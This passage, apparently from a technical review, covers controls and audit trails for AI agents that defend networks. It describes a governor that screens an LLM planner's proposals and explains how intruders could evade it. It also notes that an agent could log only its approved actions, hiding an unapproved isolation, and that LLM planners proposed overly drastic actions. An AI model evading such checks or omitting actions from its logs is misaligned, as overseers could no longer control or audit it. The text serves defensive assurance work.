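The checks described so far would allow a drastic response to weak evidence if the response was on the list and worked as intended. *Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also compares how drastic each proposed action is with how strong the evidence for it is. A planner, which can be a set of rules or a language model, proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary. A deterministic program called the governor accepts or refuses it. A third program carries out accepted actions after checking the governor's signed receipt, and it can only update settings in filters that engineers installed beforehand.

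The governor accepts an action only if all five of these conditions, or invariants, hold:

1. **Valid form.** The action belongs to the vocabulary and its values are in range.
2. **Flow safety.** A restrictive action does not touch protected traffic, such as medical alarms, unless the operator's policy explicitly exempts it.
3. **Resource bound.** The action leaves at least a reserve r_min of bandwidth for protected services.
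4. **Temporal stability.** At least Δ_min time steps have passed since the last approved action on the same target.
5. **Proportionality.** The impact of the action is no greater than φ(s, u), a bound that depends on the severity s of the threat and the uncertainty u of the measurements.

Both s and u run from 0 to 1. The prototype calculates the bound as

φ(s, u) = max(1, 4s · c(u)),

where c(u) is 1 as long as u is at most 0.5, and then falls in a straight line to 0 at u = 1. Between those points, c(u) = 2(1 − u).

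If the severity is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.6, then c(0.6) is 0.8 and the bound is 4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.88. Rate limiting, which slows traffic down, has an impact of 2 and passes. Escalation, which sends traffic to a more powerful inspection system, has an impact of 3 and fails. Isolation has an impact of 4, so it needs a severity of exactly 1 and an uncertainty of at most 0.5. The table gives the lowest severity at which each action passes the proportionality test.

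| Action | Impact | Uncertainty up to 0.5 | Uncertainty 0.6 | Uncertainty 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, or ask a person | 0 | Any | Any | Any |
| Roll back | 1 | Any | Any | Any |
| Limit traffic rate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Escalate inspection | 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | Never |
| Isolate non-critical traffic | 4 | 1 | Never | Never |

When the governor refuses an action, it returns the reason and sometimes a milder alternative, so the planner can try again.

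Ahmad and colleagues tested the system on a very small network. The gateway to a university 5G test network was a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Three microcontrollers sent it short alarm messages ten times a second and larger routine messages once a second. The planner was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a language model far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

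In a run without an attack, the language model made 473 decisions. Of these, 422 led to no action, usually because the model wrote prose instead of a structured proposal. The governor refused 38 of the remaining 51. Nineteen had an invalid form, such as a rate limit of zero, 5 would have restricted protected traffic, and 14 were too drastic for the evidence. The 19 invalid proposals reflect the weakness of this model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer. The other 19 are more worrying because the network could have carried them out.

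The researchers also simulated an attacker who tries to make the defences switch back and forth. A test program sent proposals at twice the permitted rate, and the governor refused 149 of 300, or 49.7%. About half should be refused at that rate, so the result confirms little more than that the timer works. The prototype's minimum gap between changes was half a second, which still permits 172,800 changes a day to one target. For a branch router, an operator would want a limit much closer to Smith and Pai's three.

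In every run, the governor made 99% of its decisions in under 130 microseconds, so a network could run checks like these even in the fast radio loops where no person can review each action. But the checks do not remove the delay before an approved change takes full effect. Another simulated attack timed bursts of traffic to that delay, which averaged 2.6 milliseconds and let through about 1,280 bytes each time.

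The experiment doesn't establish how much damage the governor prevented. Alarm messages arrived just as regularly when the rule-based planner ran without a governor, and the researchers did not run the language model without one. They also don't report how many of the 13 accepted proposals were good. The network was never busy enough to trigger the resource check, and the attacks did not trigger the options to ask a person or roll back.

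### Can an operator ignore how good the planner is?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that adaptive security "does not need to trust the author of an action". This is right in one important respect. If the governor works and nothing can bypass it, even a malicious planner cannot restrict protected traffic or change settings faster than the timer allows. An operator can therefore replace the model without proving again that these limits hold.

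But the governor can only reject proposals, so the operator still depends on the planner to detect an intruder and propose a response. If the intruder hides the signs of an attack and the planner proposes to keep monitoring, the governor will accept, because monitoring has an impact of 0. Ahmad and colleagues describe this attack, but their proportionality test does not stop it.

The governor also depends on its measurements of severity and uncertainty. The prototype measures severity by dropped packets and congested queues, which makes sense for a flood of hostile traffic. An intruder who quietly copies files through the branch router might cause neither. Severity would then stay near 0, and the governor would block isolation however good the planner's other evidence was.

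An attacker could manipulate the uncertainty measure too. In one test, a script suppressed the reports from two of the three microcontrollers, and uncertainty rose to 0.6. The researchers count this as a success because the system detected that its information had become less reliable. However, the formula rules out isolation at that level of uncertainty, even if severity is 1. An intruder who can suppress enough reports can therefore prevent automatic isolation, the strongest response. The planner could still send the decision to a person for approval, so this design needs someone on call.

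Extrapolating from three devices to thousands is also hard. Ahmad and colleagues leave open how several governors would share information about recent actions. Without some coordination, each governor could approve a change that is reasonable locally, but the combined changes could cut off a region.

### Matching the checks to the authority

An operator would not want the same checks for a guest Wi-Fi access point as for a router that serves a whole branch. Bilal and colleagues propose a simple risk score for a change Δ:

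Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ)).

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect. Novelty measures how far the change departs from those known to be safe, and Coverage measures how well the tests exercise the settings the change touches. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. The software may act alone only if the change complies with policy, passes verification and has a risk no higher than a threshold θ.

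Suppose an operator scores each factor from 0 to 1 and chooses weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with a threshold of 0.3. Isolating a guest access point might score 0.05 for blast, 0.1 for novelty and 0.9 for coverage, for a risk of 0.075. Isolating the branch router might score 0.4 for blast, 0.5 for novelty and 0.5 for coverage, for a risk of 0.45. The software could then isolate the access point but would have to ask before isolating the router.

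I made up these numbers. Bilal and colleagues offer the score as a template without calibrated weights, so any operator would also have to make up its own at first.

A careless measure of novelty could give too much weight to earlier successes, as Rogers's risk algorithm did. A weighted sum can also give a familiar, well-tested change a low risk score even if the change could take down the whole network, so an operator should set a separate limit on blast radius.

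Bilal and colleagues place the score within what they call an operational assurance contract, Cₖ = (Tₖ, Rₖ, Gₖ, Uₖ, Bₖ), where k is the level of authority that an agent has. For an agent that may isolate branch routers, the contract might contain:

- T, the permitted tools: reading telemetry, drafting changes and running one pre-written isolation procedure
- R, the required evidence: the router's login records, a second source that the router does not control, and a current test of the backup link
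- G, the gates: policy, verification and the risk threshold
- U, the duties around the change: staged rollout, rollback and an audit trail
- B, the budgets: limits on time, tool calls and risk

A run meets the contract only if the agent collected all the required evidence, stayed within budget, passed the gates before every action and followed the rollout and audit rules. People can check each part against the records afterwards, which makes the contract more useful than a general statement that an agent is "supervised". The contract is still a proposal, and Bilal and colleagues do not claim that any system fully meets it.

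Their literature review suggests that assurance weakens as agents gain authority. They searched for work published up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 operational systems based on language models. Eight could only read and diagnose, and six of those had some connection to production networks or services. The other five could propose or make limited changes, but four of them had undergone only controlled tests. None of the 13 studies tested the full chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

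Thirteen systems is a small sample, and companies may have tested more than they publish. Ericsson, for instance, describes automatic rollback in its agent for NBN Co. Still, the gap is serious because it affects the agents that can change the network, where rollback matters most.

### When acceptable decisions conflict

Conflicts between loops can also arise after each decision has passed its own checks. In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, an energy controller in a mobile network decides to switch off a radio carrier (a band of frequencies that carries traffic) because demand is low. The decision passes its checks. Before the software carries it out, another controller predicts a surge in traffic and asks for more capacity. Neither controller has made a mistake, but it is no longer safe to switch off the carrier.

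They propose storing each decision as d = (a, α, δ), where a is the action, α the assumptions behind it and δ the resources and other loops it depends on. Just before execution, an assurance layer tests whether the assumptions still hold and whether another loop has a conflicting plan. It can then accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or roll it back if it has already run. In the example, the layer reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off. A test just before execution might also have caught the out-of-date plan in the AWS outage.

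The extra test, the decision and its execution must all fit within the loop's deadline. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly, since 20 loops form 190 pairs. Belter and Głąbowski suggest checking only loops that share a resource and, if time runs out, rejecting the action with the lower priority. They have not tested the design.

Priorities would be especially hard to set for security. Suppose the software isolates the branch router, and a separate loop that keeps services running detects that the branch is offline. That loop might restore the connection through a backup link and let the intruder back in. The security loop would then isolate the branch again. Belter and Głąbowski rank service continuity above energy saving, which is reasonable, but if an operator also ranked it above containment, the repair loop would override the isolation. The operator has to set this order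 in advance, and the repair loop has to receive a signal that the outage is deliberate.

Sinha and colleagues produced similar conflicts on real equipment, using five phones and a 5G radio. One xApp divided capacity among three groups of users, while another guaranteed a minimum share to one phone in each group. In 17 minutes, they recorded 147 cases in which a guarantee exceeded its group's cap, 49 in which the guarantees added up to more than the cell's total capacity, and 11 in which a group's allocation kept changing. These counts are a poor guide to how often conflicts would occur in practice, because the researchers made conflict certain by setting each guarantee at 40% when no group could ever receive more than 39%. The experiment does show that simple arithmetic on the proposed commands can detect such conflicts.

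Testing applications before deployment can catch some of these problems. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes an existing tool, PACIFISTA, that profiles applications in a sandbox and estimates how severely they would conflict, but does not resolve individual conflicts in a running network. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) adds that such tests do not check whether the resulting performance loss is tolerable.

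It may be better to intervene in only some conflicts. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulated four xApps and compared the expected benefit of each intervention with its cost. The system deferred action in 66.8% of conflicts, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated the other 13.4%. By the study's own measure, each intervention yielded 3.9 times as much utility as under a policy of always intervening. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) applies triage to a common conflict between coverage and energy saving, also in simulation. Deferring may be fine when the only consequence is a slightly slower connection. But if one loop is about to reconnect a compromised router, waiting could give the intruder time to reach head office.

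## What must an audit trail record, and how is it protected from tampering?

Admission checks limit what a learning component can do, but they do not show whether a particular isolation was right. Someone has to judge that afterwards from the decision record, which is the stored evidence of one decision. An audit trail is the ordered, protected collection of these records.

An auditor might work for the operator, a customer or a regulator. For the branch router, the auditor would ask what data the software had, which model made the decision, what the checks blocked, who approved the isolation and what changed on the network. The log line "router isolated, 02:14" records only part of what changed.

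### The fields of a decision record

Smith and Pai require a record of seven items for every repair: the time, the anomaly that triggered it, the language model's full prompt and response, the target's state before the action, its state after, the outcome, and whether a person approved the action. The table compares this list with a fuller record, using illustrative entries for the branch router.

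| Auditor's question | Field | Entry for the branch router | Do Smith and Pai require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the decision? | Score, threshold and time | 0.94 against a threshold of 0.90, at 02:11:40 | Yes |
| What did the software know? | Inputs, with their sources and ages | 41 login records, 15 minutes of connection data, the last test of the backup link | Only the trigger's readings and whatever the prompt contained |
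| Which software decided? | Versions of models, rules and thresholds | Classifier 7.3, the language model's name and version, policy file 112 | No |
| What did the model propose? | Full prompt and response | Isolate the router from the head-office end | Yes |
| What did the checks refuse? | Every proposal, with the result and reason | Refused a first draft that blocked the repair team, passed the second | They recommend a notification |
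| Who approved it? | Person, time and exact action | The engineer on call, at 02:13:50, for one access list on one link | Only whether a person approved |
| What ran? | Target and commands | That access list, at 02:14:05 | Not as a separate field |
| What changed? | State before and after | The link's saved settings; afterwards, only repair traffic passed | Yes |
| How did it end? | Outcome | An engineer traced the odd login to a contractor and reconnected the branch at 06:40 | Success, failure or rollback |

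The missing version numbers matter most. If the supplier updates a model on Tuesday and false flags double on Wednesday, an auditor needs the version numbers to connect the two events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for software agents that fills this gap by storing fingerprints of the agent program and its tools, along with the version of each policy that a check applied.

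An audit trail must also record more about an approval than a yes or no. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a made-up example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no confirmation for that recipient and attachment, so the email violated the policy.

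An operator could have the same problem if an engineer approved blocking one suspicious connection and the agent then isolated the whole branch. The approval record should list the target and the commands, and it should be stored in a system that the agent cannot write to. Such a record still doesn't show whether the engineer understood the request.

A log of commands also doesn't show how information was changed or lost before it reached the model. An agent working on a long incident condenses its history to save space, and the summary may drop an instruction such as "do not cut off this branch during stocktaking". In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) planted faults, including dropped instructions, in 120 of 240 test runs. They could detect 16.7% of the faulty runs from a log of tool calls and 98.3% from records of every transfer into or out of the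 model's working text, its memory and its environment. They chose both the faults and the record fields, so the test favours their design, but it shows how much a command log can miss.

Separate, named fields also make the records easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the check that had examined a harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which only one was correct. A query on the relevant field returned only that match.

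### Refusals and decisions not to act

The governor that Ahmad and colleagues built adds only approved actions to its audit log. The log of the language model's test run would therefore contain 13 entries and omit the 38 refusals. Some of the refused proposals would have restricted protected traffic, which an operator would surely want to know before giving the model more authority. A sudden rise in refusals could also be an early sign of a bad update or of an attacker manipulating the model's inputs. Sometimes the refusal itself is a mistake, as when the check blocks the isolation of a router that an intruder controls.

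The audit trail should also record decisions not to act. If an intruder entered the branch router on 3 March and the classifier flagged it on 12 March, the auditor will want the scores for the nine days in between to see whether, for example, they were just under the threshold or the classifier received no data. Smith and Pai require every detection decision to be logged with the method, reading, normal range and threshold, so that the entry explains why the software "was or was not" raising an alarm. Without entries for the negative decisions, nobody can estimate how many intrusions the classifier misses or test whether a lower threshold would have helped.

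### How much there is to store

This requirement produces a lot of data. Software that checks 200 metrics on a router every minute makes 288,000 detection decisions a day. An operator with 5,000 routers would have 1.44 billion decisions a day to record. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per record with all their protections in place. At that size, the operator would generate about 737 gigabytes a day, or 269 terabytes a year.

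Language-model exchanges are long but much less frequent than detection decisions. Smith and Pai limit an agent to 20 queries an hour by default, or 480 a day. At an assumed 20 kilobytes each, these exchanges take up less than 10 megabytes per router per day, compared with 147 megabytes for the detection decisions. Dropping prompts is therefore probably the wrong way to save space.

The draft recommends keeping records of anomalies and repairs for at least 365 days by default, although the law may require a different period. It sets no default for the far more numerous decisions that nothing was wrong. An operator could keep records of every decision that came close to the threshold and a random 1% of the others. But if an intrusion left traces in ten ordinary-looking readings, the sample would have just under a 10% chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore a poor way to reconstruct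 a particular attack, especially if the intruder deliberately stayed below the threshold, though it works well for estimating error rates.

If a detector always gives the same output for the same input, a better option is to store the raw readings and recompute any decision later. At perhaps 8 bytes per reading, this takes about 2.3 megabytes per router a day. The operator must also keep every old version of the detector and its normal ranges, or the recomputed decision may differ from the original.

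Long prompts and device configurations can go in a separate store, with only a fingerprint and a pointer in the decision record. Shah and Kathrotia use this approach, and their records average 524 bytes. If somebody deletes the stored prompt, nobody can reconstruct it from the fingerprint, which can only verify a copy found elsewhere. Both stores therefore need the same retention period.

The draft's architecture diagram places the audit trail on the network device, where an intruder who controls the router might reach it. The draft also bars the agent from making repairs without a working trail and tells it to stop detecting anomalies if it can't write to storage. These rules are cautious for ordinary faults, but an intruder could switch off the detector by filling the router's disk. Sending records to another machine as the agent creates them would reduce both risks. It would also help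 in an outage like Rogers's, where engineers could not get the error logs from the failed routers.

### Hash chains

Most designs for protecting a log use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character of the input changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

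A hash chain links each record to everything before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, uses the standard form:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and || means joining the two. If somebody changes record 500 in a log of 1,000, h₅₀₀ and all later values no longer match. The software must always write the same data as the same bytes, or a harmless difference in formatting will look like tampering.

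However, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the 501 affected values in a fraction of a second. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another permission system for agents, acknowledges that an auditor can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. *PerceptFence* (2026), which filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen, has a chain checker that accepts an empty log or one missing its most recent entries, which are often the ones an intruder most wants to remove.

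Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event. It also missed all ten forks, in which a dishonest operator keeps two versions of the log that share a beginning and then diverge, because each version is valid by itself. The researchers detected every attack once they also grouped the events into trees and published a fingerprint of each group outside the operator's control.

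### Merkle trees

A hash chain is also an inefficient way to prove to an outsider that a log contains a particular record. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving the presence of a random event in a chained log of 80 million events would take an average of 40 million fingerprints, or 800 megabytes. Their prototype, which arranged the fingerprints in a tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

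In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains. This value, the root, depends on every record. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites:

- for a record d, the leaf is H(0x00 || d);
- for two neighbouring values, the parent is H(0x01 || left || right).

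The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes in the middle of the tree as a record.

Suppose the operator's log has 1,048,576 records and the auditor wants to know whether the router's record is among them.

1. The auditor hashes the record to get its leaf.
2. The operator supplies the neighbouring leaf, and the auditor hashes the pair to get their parent.
3. The operator supplies that parent's neighbour, and they continue up the tree.
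4. The auditor compares the final result with a root obtained earlier, which the operator can no longer change.

Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, this proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Doubling the size of the log adds one more hash. The auditor does not need to see the other records, which helps when those records concern other customers.

A similar proof shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's records in their original order. The proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of this size. But it only helps if somebody asks for it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a root can tamper freely with the records beneath it. Laurie and colleagues add that a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different people, so users have to trust the operator unless they can compare the versions they received.

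The operator in the example could send its latest root every minute to the branch's owner, an outside auditor or a timestamping service. An intruder who took over the log server could then rewrite at most the last minute's records undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 1,000 roots. The price depends on the number of roots, not records, so publishing one root a minute for the whole network would cost about $3.30 a day. They reasonably recommend a blockchain only where the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. An operator and its customer could usually name one in their contract.

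Trees also let an operator delete old records openly. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients label the records that the operator must keep, and the tree carries those labels up to the branches above each record. The operator can then delete a branch and prove that it contained no labelled records. In one test, they deleted 98% of the records. An operator could use the method to discard records of routine detection decisions while showing that it had kept every record of an isolation.

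### Shared keys and signatures

The governor that Ahmad and colleagues built issues a receipt for every action it approves:

ρ = ⟨t, a, H(x), HMACₖ(t | a | H(x))⟩

The receipt contains the time step t, the action a, a hash of the situation x that the governor considered, and an HMAC code calculated with a secret key k. A program verifies the code by recalculating it with the same key and comparing the results, so any party that can verify a receipt can also forge one.

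According to the paper, only the governor holds the key. But the program that changes the traffic filters has to verify each receipt, so it must either have a copy of the key or ask the governor. If it has a copy, an intruder who took over that program could change a filter and forge a matching receipt. The arrangement is even less suitable for a dispute between companies, because the operator could not let the branch's owner verify receipts without also letting the owner forge them, and the owner would have no proof that the operator had not forged any.

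Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The governor would sign with a private key, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge one. Signing is slower, though. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one 2009 processor core when it signed a new root for every event, and signing took 83% of the processing time. They estimated that signing one root in 16 would raise the rate to 17,000 events a second, just above the 16,667 detection decisions a second that 5,000 routers would produce. Isolations are rare enough that an operator could sign each one individually.

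The receipt also records the situation only as a hash, from which nobody can recover details such as the traffic readings, the list of protected services and the governor's recent decisions. Unless the operator stores the full snapshot separately, an auditor can confirm that the governor approved the isolation at a particular moment but can't tell whether the evidence justified it.

### What an intact log cannot prove

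Hashes and signatures show whether a record has changed since the software wrote it, but not whether it was true. If an intruder controls the branch router and sends false login records, the log will preserve them unchanged. Bindschaedler and colleagues also point out that once an intruder fully controls the logging machine, nothing can guarantee that new entries are true.

Hashes and signatures also cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent isolates three routers, two with approval and one without, and logs only the two approved cases. On another day it isolates only those two. The two logs could be identical, with valid hashes and signatures, so an auditor cannot tell from the logs alone which day included a violation. Zhao proves that if only the audited party writes the records, an auditor can never confirm that every action followed the policy. Finding a violation is easier,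 because one well-documented unapproved action is enough.

In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log outside that software flagged all 28.

Published checkpoints can reveal that a record was removed from the log, but not that an action was never logged. *Mandato* therefore goes too far in stating that an auditor can verify completeness from the log and its checkpoints without trusting the operator. This is true only if no action can bypass the system that writes the records.

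The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. For the branch router, this could be the log of the server that grants access to network equipment, as long as every change has to go through that server. The operator would check each record for entries missing from the other. If a change has no decision record, somebody may have bypassed the agent or deleted an entry. If a decision record has no matching change, the command may have failed or the record may be made up. Zhao's proofs assume that the second writer is honest and accurate. Neither log would include a change that an engineer made by plugging a laptop into the router.

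### Clock errors

Comparing logs from different machines also depends on their clocks agreeing. Ahmad and colleagues tried to measure how long alarm messages took to travel from three small devices to their gateway, but the clocks drifted apart during long runs, and some messages appeared to arrive before they were sent. The researchers dropped this measurement and used only the gateway's clock.

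In an audit, the same error could make a cause appear to come after its effect. If the branch router's clock is two minutes fast, a suspicious login at 02:13 appears as 02:15, one minute after the isolation it triggered. The hash chain does not solve this, because it preserves only the order in which records reached the log, which can differ from the order of events. It is safer to record both the device's time and the time the log received the entry, and to measure the difference between the clocks regularly.

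Clock errors can also weaken the checks. Smith and Pai count recent actions from timestamps in the audit trail, so restarting the agent does not reset its hourly limit. But if the clock jumps forward by an hour, five recent actions will look more than an hour old and the agent could take five more.

### Secrets and personal data

A complete audit trail would be very useful to an intruder. The saved state of a router can include passwords and encryption keys, and a prompt may list staff names, login times and the layout of the network. The prompt may also contain hostile text that an attacker planted for a language model to read. Smith and Pai require the agent to remove secrets when it logs its own settings at startup, but they do not repeat this requirement for device snapshots or full prompts.

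Replacing names with ordinary hashes gives little protection, because anyone with a list of a company's 2,000 employees can hash every name and look for matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and restricted or encrypted storage for the full text. An outsider without the key cannot hash the names to find matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so that an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the others.

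Encryption also helps reconcile a permanent log with a duty to delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the software clears old encrypted contents but keeps the rest of each entry, including a fingerprint of the contents. Auditors can still verify the chain, and the software records the deletion as a new entry. An operator can delete keys instead, but must delete every key that could recover the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted event key. Deletion also limits oversight, because an auditor can then see that the software isolated the router but can't read the evidence behind the decision.

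### Running a decision again

An auditor may want to replay a decision by giving the same inputs to the same software. This works well for admission checks because they are fixed rules, so an auditor who has the agent's proposal, the saved situation and the right version of the rules should get the same result. A classifier's decision can usually be replayed too, if the operator has kept the model file, the threshold and the code that prepared the inputs.

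A language model that another company hosts is much harder to replay. The supplier may have updated or withdrawn it since the isolation, and many models choose their words partly at random. Even a complete copy of the prompt may not include everything that affected the output. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the server retained data from an abandoned line of work whose text no longer appeared in the request. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. They expect this mainly in long sessions where the server keeps its state, and they recommend flagging in the record when the supplier hides that state.

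The operator therefore has to save the model's full response when it arrives, along with the supplier-reported name and version and the request settings. If a replay six months later produces a different recommendation, that does not show that someone falsified the log, because the model or its hidden state may have changed. The auditor can still run the saved response through the saved rules to check whether the isolation should have passed.

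## Can an auditor find out why a model made a decision?

A replay can confirm that the classifier gave the branch router a score of 0.94, but it doesn't show why. The engineer on call at 02:13 mainly needs to know whether this alarm is right. According to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026), security analysts face hundreds or thousands of alerts, so an explanation that helps them confirm an alert faster is very valuable. Knowing how an intruder got in also helps them close that route.

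The auditor needs to know whether the AI model decides on proper grounds across all its cases. If every compromised router in the training data happened to be the same old model, the classifier might flag that router model wherever it appears. When this catches a real intruder, the engineer has no reason to complain, but the auditor does, because the classifier relied on the router's model rather than on signs of an intrusion.

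The engineer usually needs a *local* explanation, which describes one decision, while the auditor usually needs a *global* explanation, which describes how the model decides in general.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution is the most common kind of local explanation. It divides a score among the model's inputs, or features. Many tools use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The share of feature i is

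φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. The value v(S) is the score the model would be expected to give if it knew only the features in S. The formula averages how much the score rises when feature i joins, over every order in which the features could join.

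Suppose the classifier uses only two features: a login from an unfamiliar address, and connections to a new server. It gives a router with neither a score of 0.10, one with only the login 0.30, one with only the connections 0.50, and one with both 0.94. With two features, each weight is ½:

- Login: ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.94 − 0.50) = 0.32
- Connections: ½(0.50 − 0.10) + ½(0.94 − 0.30) = 0.52

The shares add up to 0.84, the difference between this router's score and the score of a router with neither feature. The connections appear to be the main reason for the flag.

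That conclusion depends on how the software defines an absent feature. The example compared the branch with a router that had neither feature. If the software instead compared it with a router at a site where connections to new servers are routine, the starting score would be 0.50, the login would get a share of 0.44 and the connections would get 0. The main reason would change even though the model, the router and the score stayed the same. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley method that treat absent features differently, and warn that versions with a fixed comparison point are highly sensitive to the choice of that point. An operator should therefore store the comparison point with the explanation.

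Exact calculation is also impractical for most real classifiers because the number of groups doubles with each feature, reaching about 3 × 10²³ at 78 features. Tools such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

Even an exact attribution describes only the model's behavior, not what happened on the network. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that SHAP values show a statistical relationship between features and predictions, and cannot by themselves prove malicious intent. A share of 0.52 means that the connections raised the score, but not that an intruder made them.

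### Counterfactuals and causal graphs

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the example, if the login had come from a familiar address, the score would have been 0.50, below the threshold of 0.90, and the classifier would not have flagged the router. The engineer can then check whether there is an innocent reason for the unfamiliar address. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, considers counterfactuals particularly suitable for security analysts because they give analysts something to check.

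However, a decision usually has more than one counterfactual. Without the connections, the score would have been 0.30, also below the threshold. Someone who wanted to blame the contractor who logged in could present only the first counterfactual, and it would be accurate.

To find out what happened on the network, the engineer needs a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A stolen password or a contractor's visit could cause the unfamiliar login, and an intruder or a software update could cause the new connections. Each possible cause should also leave other evidence. For example, an update would probably make many branches contact the same server that night. Bilal and colleagues describe causal and dependency graphs as interpretable and say they locate faults with little computation. They ask how language-model agents can complement these graphs instead of masking them.

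A causal graph is useful only if it includes the true cause. It also explains the event rather than the classifier's decision, so it may show an auditor that a flag was wrong but not why the classifier raised it.

### Shortcuts in published security models

For a global explanation, researchers often train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Decision trees are popular surrogates because a person can follow their yes-or-no questions. A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its answers match the original model's, whether or not those answers are correct.

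*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a system that extracts such trees. Trustee trains many trees on the original model's answers and selects the one that agrees most with the others. It then keeps only the branches that cover the most decisions, and the user chooses how many branches to keep. For classifiers, Trustee measures fidelity by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the tree's labels for a class that match the original model's, and R is the share of the original model's labels for that class that the tree reproduces.

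The researchers applied Trustee to seven published models with public code and data, partly to look for shortcuts. These are rules that work on the training data for reasons unrelated to the real task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. With position controlled for, the network did no better than guessing.

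One of the seven models used the first 784 bytes of each session to separate traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic almost perfectly. A decision tree with three questions reproduced all of its decisions. The first question was whether byte 49 was greater than 17, which has no obvious connection with VPNs. The data files showed that the model had learned a difference in how the traffic was recorded. The ordinary samples included an Ethernet header and about 90% of the VPN samples did not, which shifted the position of the later bytes. Byte 49 held a protocol number in the VPN samples without the header and part of a computer's hardware address in the others.

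Another model detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server reveal data from its memory. The full tree had 899 nodes, too many for a person to understand. The pruned tree showed that the size of the server's largest reply was enough to identify every Heartbleed sample. When the researchers removed that feature, the timing of the replies worked almost as well. They found that the attacker in the recorded traffic had never closed the connection between messages. When they generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, the model detected none.

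A third model, nPrintML, was trained to detect several kinds of attack from 4,480 features, most of them single bits of packet headers. The tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that falls by one at each router. In the training data, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter was enough to tell them apart. On traffic from a university campus, the model recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

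| Model's task | F1 on the original kind of data | Changed test | F1 on the changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify VPN traffic | 0.955 | First 128 bytes scrambled | 0.398 |
| Detect Heartbleed | 1.000 | Attacks that close the connection | 0.000 |
| Detect several kinds of attack | 0.999 | Campus traffic | 0.282 |

(Here F1 compares the model with the correct labels. Scrambling 128 bytes also destroys legitimate information, so the VPN result is the least conclusive.)

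*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, extended the count to nine models from eight papers. All nine had F1 scores close to 1, but the group judged none of them credible and traced every problem to the training data. The group found the papers through an informal search and included only reproducible ones, so the sample does not show how common shortcuts are. Several of the papers were influential, though, and the one behind the Heartbleed data had more than 4,000 citations.

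The trees were less reliable than their fidelity scores suggest. The VPN tree matched every one of the model's decisions, but the model still had an F1 of 0.955 after the three bytes the tree used were scrambled, because it used other shortcuts as well. The new Heartbleed attacks produced replies about as large as the old ones, so the tree's first test would apparently have caught attacks that the classifier missed. A tree that matches the model on old data may therefore not match it on new data, where an auditor most needs it to.

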